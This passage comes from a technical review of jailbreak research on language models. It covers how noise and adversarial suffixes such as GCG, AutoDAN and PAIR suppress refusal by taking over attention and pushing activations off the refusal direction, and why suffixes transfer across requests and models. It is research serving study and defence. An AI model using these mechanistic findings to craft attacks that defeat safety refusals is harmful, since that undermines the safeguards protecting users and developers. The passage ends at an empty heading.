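These profiles describe each model at one noise level, which Biroli chose separately for each model to put typical success rates between 1% and 5%. The results depend heavily on that level. In Qwen 2.5 3B, roughly tripling the noise lowered the mean fixed part from 5.0 to 1.4. In Llama, increasing it by about 30% raised the median success rate from zero to 18%. The Gemma and Llama fits also use only 100 requests each, with 40 alterations and 32 replies per alteration. The contrast between the two models is large enough to take seriously, but part of it could come from the choice of noise. Llama and Gemma also had different kinds of safety training, and Biroli leaves open whether that explains the contrast.

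### How the judge changes the barrier

All these barriers depend on Granite Guardian, a small model that judged whether each reply was unsafe. On Qwen 2.5 3B, it flagged 4.4% of replies. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same replies, and switching to it raised the mean barrier from 3.07 to 6.53. Counting only the replies that both judges flagged raised the mean to 7.56.

Biroli checked the judges by labelling 500 replies by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. With the sample weighted to match the full run, the hand labels agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. But of the harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, Granite flagged 85% and HarmBench 30%.

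Both judges may also have missed most of the harmful replies. Of the 96 replies in the sample that neither judge had flagged and that Biroli could label with confidence, 3 were harmful. Neither judge flagged 3.8 million of the 4 million replies in the run. If about 3% of those were harmful, the judges missed over 100,000 harmful replies, about four times as many as they caught between them. An estimate based on three replies is very rough, but it means that even the barrier estimated from the stricter judge's labels could be too high. The shape of the success curve is more reliable than its level, provided that the shape is similar under both judges.

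### The drifting exponent

If barriers follow a normal distribution, the success curve isn't a power law. Requests become rarer by a larger factor with each step above the mean, so the exponent of the failure rate's decline rises as N grows, roughly in proportion to log N. A Beta distribution has more very hard requests, enough to keep the exponent constant.

Biroli tested this in a separate run, with 10,000 alterations of each request and one reply to each alteration. The table gives the exponent measured on Qwen 2.5 7B at different points along the curve.

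| Tries | Exponent, Granite | Exponent, HarmBench | Biroli's prediction for HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The exponent kept rising under both judges. A tenfold increase in tries cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 2 when the exponent is 0.33 and almost 8 when it is 0.89. Over this range, no single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures, so the rise can't be due to one unusual request.

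The five-parameter model also extrapolated better than the Beta distribution used by Feng and colleagues. From the first 100 alterations, it predicted failure rates at up to 10,000. With Granite as judge, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen chat models, while the Beta distribution's were off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9.

This is consistent with the small errors Feng and colleagues reported. They predicted only as far as 1,000 tries, and on Qwen 2.5 3B the two approaches were equally accurate up to about 300. They also measured errors in percentage points of the success rate, so a prediction that 1% of requests will still fail, when the truth is 0.5%, is wrong by only half a point even though it is off by a factor of 2. The power law is a reasonable approximation over a limited range, and Biroli's data show that it no longer holds beyond that range.

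### The hardest request on the list

Biroli offers a different explanation for the exponential fall in failure rate that Halder and colleagues observed. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and after enough tries nearly all the remaining failures come from it. Its failure rate falls exponentially, so the overall rate does too. In the earlier example, only the hard half is left after 100 tries, so the overall failure rate from then on is half of 0.999ᴺ. An exponential curve can therefore appear even if the full range of possible requests has no highest barrier.

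On Qwen 2.5 3B with Granite as judge, the hardest of the 400 requests succeeded about once in 111 tries. Once N passed that number, the measured exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests. The curves for smaller subsets turned exponential earlier, as expected if the number of requests is the cause.

Judging errors contribute to the same effect. When Biroli audited the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 replies that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the replies to these requests, enough to credit most of the requests with a success within 100 tries even if every try failed. The apparent highest barrier in these data therefore comes mostly from the judge's errors. With HarmBench's labels, five requests never succeeded in 10,000 tries, and the fitted model didn't predict an exponential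 fall until about 20,000 tries.

The finite-list explanation could also account for why Halder and colleagues saw the exponential only with added text. If a suffix makes every request easier, including the hardest one, the curve will turn exponential after fewer tries. But Biroli didn't reanalyse their data, and a strong suffix might really remove the highest barriers. Repeating their experiment with a much longer list of requests would help to decide between the two explanations. The exponential should begin later if the length of the list is responsible, but change little if there is a true highest barrier.

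### Reading the barrier from activations

If the varying part of the barrier belongs to the altered prompt, it should be detectable before the model writes anything. Biroli tested this on Qwen 2.5 3B by training a linear probe to predict the logarithm of each altered prompt's chance of success. The probe used only the projection onto a fitted direction of the activation at the prompt's last token, in layer 30 of 36. Biroli first subtracted each request's average from both the activations and the target, so that differences in difficulty between requests couldn't account for the probe's accuracy.

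On requests left out of the fitting, the probe's predictions accounted for 69% of the variation between alterations (R² = 0.69). In a similar test across all five models, R² was always zero at the embeddings and highest 80% to 95% of the way through the layers, so the models compute this information rather than receive it in the noise. R² at the best layer was 0.76 for Llama but only 0.19 for Gemma. The low value fits the small variation in Gemma's barrier between alterations. Sampling error would have limited even a perfect probe to about 0.44 on Gemma.

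The probe links a behavioural quantity, the share of replies that a judge flags, to a position in activation space. A linear probe with one output always finds one direction, so this result doesn't show that refusal depends on only one. Several directions could each carry part of the signal, and the probe would combine them.

Biroli also tested whether the probe's direction affects the outcome. Without any intervention, Granite flagged 6.1% of the replies in this test. Adding a large push along the direction, about half the length of a typical activation, to every token of the prompt raised this to 15.6%. The opposite push lowered it to 2.5%, and pushes of the same size in random directions made little difference.

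However, alterations naturally differ along this direction by much less than those pushes. Two alterations that differ by a typical amount along it differ by about 1.03 in the logarithm of their chance of success. Pushing the activation by that amount at layer 30 changed the logarithm by only 0.03. When Biroli instead adjusted the noise to move the activation by a similar distance, the logarithm changed by 0.93, close to the natural difference. The noise must therefore act mainly through other directions or earlier layers, even though the probe's direction at layer 30 is a good indicator of the barrier.

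### From noise to text

Embedding noise can move a prompt to points that no string of tokens produces, so its barriers needn't match those for altered text. Biroli checked this on Qwen 2.5 3B by randomly changing characters in 100 requests. The two-part model still fitted well, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, but the fitted values differed even from those for embedding noise with roughly similar success rates. The mean barrier was 4.27 for changed characters and 5.02 for embedding noise. The model's form may be fairly general, but each kind of alteration needs its own measurements.

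Biroli didn't test random tokens added to a prompt, which would be the closest equivalent of an unguided suffix. The model doesn't apply to GCG or to the guided searches described earlier, because their tries aren't independent. It has been fitted only to language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so it's unknown whether the barriers of much larger language models also have two parts.

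## What do successful suffixes change inside a model?

To find out how a suffix works, researchers run the same request with and without it and compare the model's activations before the reply begins. Most of these studies used suffixes found by GCG, which is gradient-based, so their results apply to gradient-free searches only if both kinds of search find suffixes that work the same way.

### The refusal signal drops

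Arditi and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They chose 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a new random string of the same length. The random strings controlled for the effect of adding any text. At the last token of each prompt, they measured the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction. The cosine was high for the requests alone and with the random strings, but the suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

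Attention explains at least part of the drop. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head adds a weighted combination of information from earlier tokens to the activation. Projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction therefore measures how much that head contributes to the refusal signal. Arditi's team examined the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. With the suffix in place, these heads contributed much less, and their attention shifted from the request to the suffix.

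At least three accounts fit these observations:

- The suffix lowers the refusal signal directly, by adding something to the activations that points away from refusal.
- The suffix hides the request. The last tokens of the prompt draw on the suffix instead, so they receive little that could trigger a refusal.
- The suffix forces an agreeable opening, and the model carries on from there.

All three predict a low projection at the last token. Even a forced opening predicts this, because the activation at that token determines the first word of the reply. A model about to write "Sure" probably has little refusal signal there, whatever the cause.

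### Recognising harm without refusing

This seems to conflict with an earlier result. According to Arditi and colleagues, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) found that suffixes leave a model's representation of harmfulness largely intact. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites the 2023 paper as finding that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful attacks.

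The two teams probably measured different things, although both started by contrasting harmful and harmless instructions. Arditi's team selected a direction for its effect on refusal, while Zou's team was looking for harmfulness, and Zhao and colleagues later showed that one can change without the other. The result also depends on which tokens are measured. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so a suffix can't change the activations of the request tokens before it. It can remove signs of harm only from the activations of tokens after the request.

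A successful attack may remove only part of the signal, even at the end of the prompt. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) collected requests that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B refused in plain form but answered in altered form. The alterations included GCG suffixes, long series of example exchanges, and readable text from two automated methods, AutoDAN and PAIR. About 10,000 attempts yielded only 378 qualifying pairs of plain and altered requests for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

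In each model, about 20 attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, contributed less to refusal under attack, while a similar number, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more. Across all the middle-layer heads, the refusal signal averaged 56% of its normal strength in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Pushing eight of the suppressed heads away from refusal made Llama 3 comply with 95% of harmful requests and Llama 2 with 82%. The same push on about 20 random heads led to compliance rates of 4% and 10%, respectively. Suppressing a few heads is enough to stop refusal in most cases, but this doesn't prove that real attacks depend on it.

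Yin and colleagues also divided each head's output according to which tokens it came from. In the suppressed heads, the added text typically contributed −1.5, measured in standard deviations from the average for harmless prompts, while the request itself contributed close to zero. This is evidence that the added text pushes directly against refusal. In the strengthened heads, the added text contributed about +1.5. Most of the surviving harm signal in those heads came from the attack text, so its survival doesn't mean that the heads were responding to the request. These figures pool several kinds of attack, and a meaningless suffix may behave differently from readable attack text, which can itself sound suspicious.

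A model can detect harm and still comply if detecting harm and producing a refusal are separate steps. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) compared 18 base models with their chat-trained versions. Harm was easier to detect in the attention outputs, while the MLPs did more to make a refusing first word likely. Chat training strengthened this effect of the MLPs in all 18 models without consistently making harm easier to detect. The two steps are causally linked. Altering attention in earlier layers changed the refusal signal, and much of that change disappeared when the researchers reset the later MLP outputs to their original values. A suffix could break this link while leaving harm detectable in the activations.

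### More than an agreeable opening

GCG selects suffixes that make an agreeable opening likely, but the successful ones that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B worked mainly through the closing template tokens, which come before the reply. The researchers took 1,000 successful combinations of a request and a GCG suffix and stopped one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every success became a failure when they did this to the template tokens, but few did when they did it to the reply.

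All three accounts predict this first result. Blocking that connection in every layer leaves the template tokens much as they would be without a suffix, so the model starts its usual refusal.

In a second version of the test, the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves, so the suffix no longer had to produce one. GCG suffixes still succeeded more often than a meaningless control string. For most suffixes, blocking the connection to the template tokens still turned more than 60% of the successes into failures. The suffix must therefore change something in the template tokens that keeps the model from refusing after it has begun to agree.

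Ben-Tov's team then tried to make failed attacks succeed. They took 300 pairs of prompts, where each pair shared a request but had different suffixes, one that failed and one that worked. They copied the output of attention at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one. In most cases the model then complied, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix. Copying the first few tokens of the reply as well increased compliance only a little more. A GCG suffix evidently has most of its effect on refusal before the reply begins.

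Some evidence suggests that agreement and refusal depend on separate components. *JailbreakLens* (2024) locates a signal for agreement in one attention head at layer 26 and a signal for refusal in another at layer 21, in Llama 2 7B and the related model Vicuna 7B. A suffix could therefore strengthen agreement without affecting refusal, but the tests on Gemma suggest that GCG suffixes usually affect refusal too.

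### When the model must answer with a letter

An ordinary instruction can fix the opening of a reply even more strictly than a suffix. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Both models received each question in open-ended form, and again with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1%. Refusals almost vanished in the multiple-choice form, even for questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended.

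The instruction, not the options, caused the change. For the questions Llama usually refused, the chance of a refusing first word was about 50% with the options alone and about 5% once the researchers added the instruction. The refusal signal was also weaker in multiple-choice form. At layer 11, the cosine with the refusal direction was below 0.04, compared with between 0.11 and 0.12 for the same questions in open-ended form and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. The difference in Qwen was much smaller and less certain.

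A prompt that only restricts the form of the reply can have a low projection onto the refusal direction. This weakens the case that Arditi's result reflects a direct attack on refusal. But a simple competition between possible openings of the reply doesn't explain the forced-letter result either. The refusal signal was already low at layer 11, while the correct letter became likely only at layers 15 to 18. The instruction must therefore weaken refusal before the correct letter becomes likely.

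Epifantsev's team also switched off the ten heads that did most to support the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and that of a refusing first word rose from under 1% to 5%. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. Any probability the letter loses must go to other words, but if they had all gained in proportion, the refusing word would have reached only about 1.2%, so the letter and the refusal do seem to compete. These heads are in layers 24 to 31, so the competition happens too late to explain the weak signal at layer 11. In Qwen, the refusing word didn't reappear.

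### Taking over attention

If a suffix hides the request, the request should contribute less to the activations at the end of the prompt. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this with a dominance score. In each layer, the output of attention at the last template token is a sum of contributions from all parts of the prompt. The score for one part is:

dominance = (that part's contribution · total output) ÷ (total output · total output)

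The dot means the same as in a projection. Suppose the request contributes (0, 1) and the suffix contributes (3, 3), so the total is (3, 4). The suffix's dominance is (9 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.84, and the request's is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16. The scores always add to 1.

The researchers attached six kinds of suffix to 30 harmful requests and averaged the dominance scores over the upper half of the layers. The six kinds were GCG suffixes, random text, irrelevant facts, style instructions, commands to begin with something harmless such as a greeting, and hand-written commands to agree. GCG suffixes had about one and a half times the dominance of any other kind. In one example, the request's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix supplied nearly all of the output in some later layers.

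Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between universality and dominance at layer 20 across 350 suffixes. The relationship held even among prompts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of compliance. Ben-Tov's team also changed the GCG search to reward suffixes that drew more attention. This raised average universality from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

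Weakening the strongest connections had the opposite effect. The researchers found the 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens with the highest attention weights, and cut their strength by 90%. They did this without using information about which tokens belonged to the suffix. The success rate on a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 points.

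These results show that taking over attention helps GCG suffixes work, but they don't separate hiding the request from pushing directly against refusal. Both effects act through the same connection, so weakening it reduces both. Dominance measures the size of the suffix's contribution, not whether it points away from refusal. One could separate the effects by leaving the attention weights unchanged and removing only the part of the suffix's contribution that lies along the refusal direction. If the suffix still worked, hiding the request would be the better explanation.

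Some optimised strings work without taking over attention. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) describes GCG strings placed before the request instead of after it. On a Llama model, these strings succeeded even though attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request. The order of the text may explain this. The request's tokens can attend to a string that comes before them, so the string can change how the model represents the request. A suffix can't do that, so it has to act on the tokens that follow it.

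### Which changes bring refusal back?

Sparse autoencoder features give a finer view of refusal than a single direction does. Yeo and colleagues also used them to study suffixes and harmless-sounding rephrasings, and concluded that these attacks suppress particular refusal features. That supports the account in which the refusal signal falls, but it doesn't show whether the suffix suppresses those features directly or reduces the information about the request that reaches them.

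Kumar and Ahuja looked for the smallest set of changes that makes a model refuse again. Their method, LOCA, starts with a request that a model refuses and an altered version that it answers. It works on the activations at one layer:

1. Match each token of the altered prompt to a token of the original, repeating or skipping tokens where the lengths differ.
2. For every token and every feature, use gradients to estimate what would happen if that feature returned to its value in the original prompt.
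3. Make the one change that should bring the probabilities for the first word of the reply closest to those for the refused request.
4. Recalculate the estimates and repeat.

On Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, and only in its later layers. Two earlier methods, which choose all their changes at once and average over tokens, usually failed even with 20 changes. For comparison, adding a refusal direction in the usual way changes every token of the prompt, which can be 50 to 200 changes.

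The positions LOCA changed fit what Ben-Tov's team found. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's text. By the middle layers, its changes had shifted towards the template tokens and punctuation. Information relevant to refusal seems to start in the user's text and collect near the end of the prompt, where GCG suffixes have their main effect.

One of Kumar and Ahuja's examples is an AutoDAN prompt that tells Llama to act as if it had special permissions. The researchers restored refusal with two changes at layer 11, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The prompt had apparently reduced the signs of harm and made the request look like ordinary programming work. None of the three accounts includes that kind of disguise. But when the researchers repeated the analysis at layer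 3, the last of the five changes strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and they suspect they misread that feature.

LOCA's prompts came from 35 attack methods, so its average of six changes doesn't describe GCG in particular. LOCA is also designed only to restore the first word of a refusal. That word usually leads to a full refusal, but restoring it could reflect either a stronger refusal signal or just a different opening.

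### Suffixes found without gradients

Random search and GCG usually optimize the same score, so their suffixes may well act alike inside a model. No published study seems to have tested this by comparing a model's activations before it replies, with and without a suffix from random search. Xu's experiment on Llama 3.2 1B came close, but it measured activations during the reply.

The closest evidence comes from AutoDAN and PAIR, which produce readable text instead of meaningless suffixes. According to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), AutoDAN starts from hand-written prompts and improves them with a genetic algorithm that uses crossover between sentences and paragraphs and a language model for mutation. PAIR needs only black-box access because it uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite the request, guided by a judge's scores.

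Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, compared both methods with GCG and a set of hand-written prompts. They applied each method to 400 HarmBench requests on three models and kept the prompts that succeeded. For each method, they then calculated the average change in activation at the last token of the user's text. In all but the earliest layers, the average change pointed away from refusal much more than chance would predict, whichever method had produced the prompt. (The size of this push is also the strongest suffix-related predictor of transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025).)

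Yu and colleagues then reset the projection onto the refusal direction to its average for the unaltered harmful requests. The success rates of all four methods fell dramatically. An attack that could force an agreeable opening despite a refusal signal of normal strength should have kept working. The result is therefore evidence that forced openings don't fully explain the success of the gradient-free methods or GCG. It is weaker evidence that the attacks lower the signal directly, since hiding the request would lower it too. The intervention is also blunt, because a strong enough push along the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests.

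*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that models attend less to the harmful words in a request as GCG improves its suffix, and that the same happens with AutoDAN and with long series of examples. This drop doesn't necessarily imply the extreme dominance that Ben-Tov's team measured for GCG suffixes. Hand-written prompts dominated much less than those suffixes in the team's experiment, so AutoDAN's readable prompts may also dominate less.

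Weng and colleagues found a possible difference between the methods. On three models, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts retained more of the harm signal than another rewriting method did, but the MLPs added little support for refusal. With GCG suffixes, the MLPs supported refusal almost as strongly as they did for plain harmful requests. However, the averages cover all the prompts from each method, and GCG had a low success rate, so its averages mostly describe suffixes that failed. They don't show that GCG works without lowering the refusal signal.

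*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a gradient-free search for suffixes on a state-space model, which has no attention for a suffix to take over and carries information forward in a running summary of the text. A suffix that succeeds on such a model has to change what the summary retains or how the model uses it.

Researchers could make the missing comparison for ordinary chat models with existing tools. They could run GCG and random search on the same model and requests, then measure the refusal projection and dominance score for both sets of suffixes. They would need to compare suffixes with similar success rates, because both measurements vary with how well a suffix works.

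## Why do suffixes carry over to other requests and models?

A search usually fits a suffix to one request on one model, but the suffix often works on other requests or models. These two kinds of transfer provide different evidence. Activations for two requests to the same model lie in the same space, so a suffix that works on both is evidence about whether the model refuses them in the same way. Different models don't share a space. They may have different numbers of layers and of entries per activation, and a direction in one has no automatic counterpart in another. Transfer between models is therefore evidence about whether they process text in related ways.

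### An uneven record

Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG in 2023, reported that suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues found similar transfer using random search, which needs no gradients. They found a suffix on GPT-4, then tried it on six of Anthropic's Claude models, which returned no log-probabilities that could guide a search. The success rate was 100% on Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% on Claude 3 Haiku, 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0% on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

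Success on these models, which are now old, was almost all or nothing, and it went from 100% to 0% between two successive versions from the same developer. A property shared by all language models can't explain that difference. However, the researchers always put the suffix inside a prompt they had written by hand, and they sampled several replies to each request. Their main results don't include a test of that prompt without the suffix, so it's unclear how much the suffix contributed.

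Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, doubted that suffixes generally transfer between models. They repeated the GCG searches on the groups of models used in the 2023 paper, tried the suffixes on 13 open models and measured how much they raised each model's success rate over the rate without a suffix. Some suffixes worked on MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained those three models with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. The suffixes generally worked better on models trained only on examples of good replies.

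Running the search on preference-optimised models didn't produce reliable transfer either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But many of these suffixes also failed on the model they came from. On Llama 2 13B, they raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points on the requests they were optimised for. A suffix that doesn't work on its own model can't show whether a working one would transfer. Andriushchenko's team reported that suffixes from random search did carry over to some extent from Llama 2 7B to 13B, though again with the hand-written prompt around them. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

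They also found that two models can refuse the same plain requests but differ greatly in how easily a suffix makes them comply. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on replies written by its chat version. Across five sets of harmful requests, the new model gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests on average, close to the chat version's 0%. But GCG reached a high success rate on the new model within its first few steps, while attacking the chat version was much slower and harder.

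### From one request to another

Transfer between requests has been more consistent. Meade's team optimised suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on 25 new requests from the same collection and on four other sets, including requests for hate speech. On four models trained only on example replies, the suffixes raised the success rate more on the 25 new requests than on the original 25. They also worked on the other sets, though less well on one.

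Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, took GCG suffixes optimised for one request to Mistral 7B and added them unchanged to unrelated requests. The attacks succeeded 51.3% of the time, and this rate varied little with the subject of either request or with how well the search had optimised the suffix. The researchers conclude that the suffixes all exploit one direction. But perhaps almost any odd string weakens this model's refusals, which would also explain why poorly optimised suffixes transfer about as well as good ones. Testing random strings of the same length would help separate these explanations.

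Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied transfer between requests in the most detail, in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests on each of four models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B). They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a human's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

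Some requests gave way to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could even fail on its own request and succeed on others. To explain these differences, Ball and colleagues defined three quantities. Write a for the activation at the end of the plain request, a′ for the activation with the suffix added, and r̂ for the refusal direction, scaled here to length 1:

refusal connectivity = a · r̂

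suffix push = a · r̂ − a′ · r̂

orthogonal shift = length of [(a′ − (a′ · r̂) r̂) − (a − (a · r̂) r̂)]

Refusal connectivity is the projection of the plain request's activation onto the refusal direction r̂, and push is how much the suffix lowers that projection. The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions, measured as the distance between the activations with and without the suffix after ablating r̂ from both.

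In the two-number example from the start of the report, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and the model refuses when the projection is above 3.9. A request at (4, 5) has a connectivity of 6.4. If a suffix moves it to (5.4, 0.2), the projection falls to 3.4, so the push is 3.0 and the model no longer refuses. Ablating r̂ turns the two points into (0.16, −0.12) and (3.36, −2.52), which are 4 apart, so the orthogonal shift is 4. The same push would not be enough for a request with a connectivity of 7.5, because it would leave the projection at 4.5.

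The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of success from a weighted sum of the quantities. They measured each quantity in standard deviations so that the weights are comparable, and gave each request and suffix its own baseline. The table shows the weights when all three quantities are in the regression.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
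|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Push had the largest weight in every model except Vicuna. In Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21, if the other quantities are average. That would raise a 1% chance of success to about 18%. In Llama 3.2, the same increase in push would raise it to only about 3%.

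Connectivity mattered most in Vicuna. This model answers some harmful requests without any suffix, and the regression included those requests, so they may account for part of connectivity's weight. The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret because it predicted more transfer in all four models on its own, but its weight in the joint regression was negative in two. Suffixes that move the prompt a long way tend to do so in every direction, so a large orthogonal shift may predict success mainly because it tends to accompany a large push.

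Similarity in meaning between the two requests predicted little about whether a suffix would carry over. The team measured similarity both with the model's own activations and with a separate network that compares sentences. In the regression, it accounted for at most 5% of the variation in success, whereas connectivity, push and orthogonal shift together accounted for 69% in Qwen, 59% in Llama 2, 50% in Vicuna and 19% in Llama 3.2.

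Like the universal suffixes found by genetic searches, this suggests that a model's refusals of different requests share a component. If each subject had a separate refusal direction, a suffix found for a request about fraud should work much better on other fraud requests than on requests about hacking. Given the low figure for Llama 3.2, something that these three quantities don't capture may also have a substantial influence.

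### Does the push cause the transfer?

The regression doesn't show that push causes success. Ball's team measured push on the same request and suffix whose outcome they were predicting, so a large push could be partly a sign that the model is about to comply, for example because the suffix has drawn the model's attention away from the request.

The researchers therefore tried two interventions, and both had small effects. In the first, they had a language model rephrase each request ten times and checked whether rephrasings with lower connectivity were easier to move. The correlation had the predicted sign but was only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2, so connectivity explained less than 1% and about 3% of the variation, respectively (the squares of the correlations).

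The second intervention changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2 so that it also rewarded suffixes with more push. The best of six reward strengths, tested on 20 requests, raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% (from 552 to 855 of 40,000 combinations). In a smaller test, rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.45% to 2.65% (from 29 to 53 of 2,000). In both tests, the strongest rewards lowered the success rate below its starting point.

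A relative gain of about 55% from rewarding push is not trivial, but almost 98% of the combinations still failed. The gain also comes from the best of six settings, which makes it look larger than it would in a fresh test. Rewarding push may have had little effect because the ordinary GCG score already rewards it, or because push doesn't cause much of the transfer on this model. Measuring how much the reward increased push would help distinguish between these explanations.

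### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Ball and colleagues also tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen and vice versa. Those from Llama 3.2 transferred much better. The regression for Llama 3.2's suffixes on Qwen gave weights of 1.34 for push and −1.26 for connectivity, similar to the regression for Qwen's own suffixes. Qwen's suffixes succeeded too rarely on Llama 3.2 for the researchers to find any significant effect.

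Different margins can explain this asymmetry, but similarity alone can't, because Llama 3.2 is as similar to Qwen as Qwen is to Llama 3.2. Suppose a suffix keeps half of its push when it moves to the other model, and a request lies 10 units inside the refused side in the first model and 4 units inside it in the second. A suffix that just succeeds on the first model has a push of 10 there and 5 on the second, so it succeeds on both. A suffix that just succeeds on the second model has a push of 4 there and only 2 on the first, where it fails.

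This fits the researchers' description of Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two models. Margins could also partly explain why Meade's team saw suffixes transfer more readily to models trained without preference optimisation. So a low transfer rate may mean that the target has a wide margin, even if the two models' representations are closely related. A high rate is also ambiguous, because a model with a narrow margin will comply with many kinds of altered prompt, including ones that have little to do with the source model.

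### Does similarity between models predict transfer?

Wertheizer's team compared how models represent harmful prompts, using a score that is high when two models represent the same pairs of prompts as similar. Within three families of models, GCG suffixes transferred better between models with higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was negative, at −0.34. Three other measures of similarity also gave positive correlations within families (0.57 to 0.74) and negative ones between them (−0.30 to −0.69).

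The negative correlations don't necessarily mean that similarity hinders transfer. If a few models with narrow margins happen to be unlike the rest, high transfer rates to those models would be enough to reverse the sign. Still, the between-family results don't support the general claim that similar representations lead to transfer. The within-family results could instead reflect similar refusal training, since models in the same family often share training data and methods.

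An experiment that makes a model less similar to others could separate the two. Wertheizer and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to represent harmful prompts less like another model does, and the success rate of suffixes from other models fell from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also pushed harmful prompts towards refusal. When the researchers removed the part of the training that reduced similarity, the success rate fell to zero, even though the two models' representations of harmful prompts remained about twice as similar as with the full training (0.58 compared with 0.28). The model trained this way also refused many more harmless requests. Reducing similarity apparently made the defence more selective, but the experiment doesn't show that it reduced transfer.

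### Similarity on harmless prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found a way to measure similarity that leaves refusal out. They gave 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations in the same model. The similarity of two models is then:

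pairs of neighbours that appear in both models' lists ÷ pairs that appear in at least one model's lists

Suppose each list had only three entries. If the prompts nearest to prompt A are B, C and D in one model and C, D and E in another, the lists share two of the four prompts that appear in either, so the models' similarity on prompt A is 0.5. The measure depends only on which prompts are close together, so it works even if the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

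To measure transfer, Angell's team altered 313 harmful requests in 33 ways and sampled ten replies from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A prompt's strength on the source model was the judge's average score for its ten replies. A prompt succeeded on the target model if at least one of its ten replies there scored 0.5 or higher out of 1. The team then calculated the chance that a random prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed. This would be 50% if strength on the source didn't help predict success on the target.

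They did this for 380 pairs, counting each direction separately. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity appeared to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results cover many methods besides suffixes, and they measure whether two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, not how often those prompts succeed. A model with a wide margin could therefore have a high transfer score even if it rarely complied.

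### Making two models more alike

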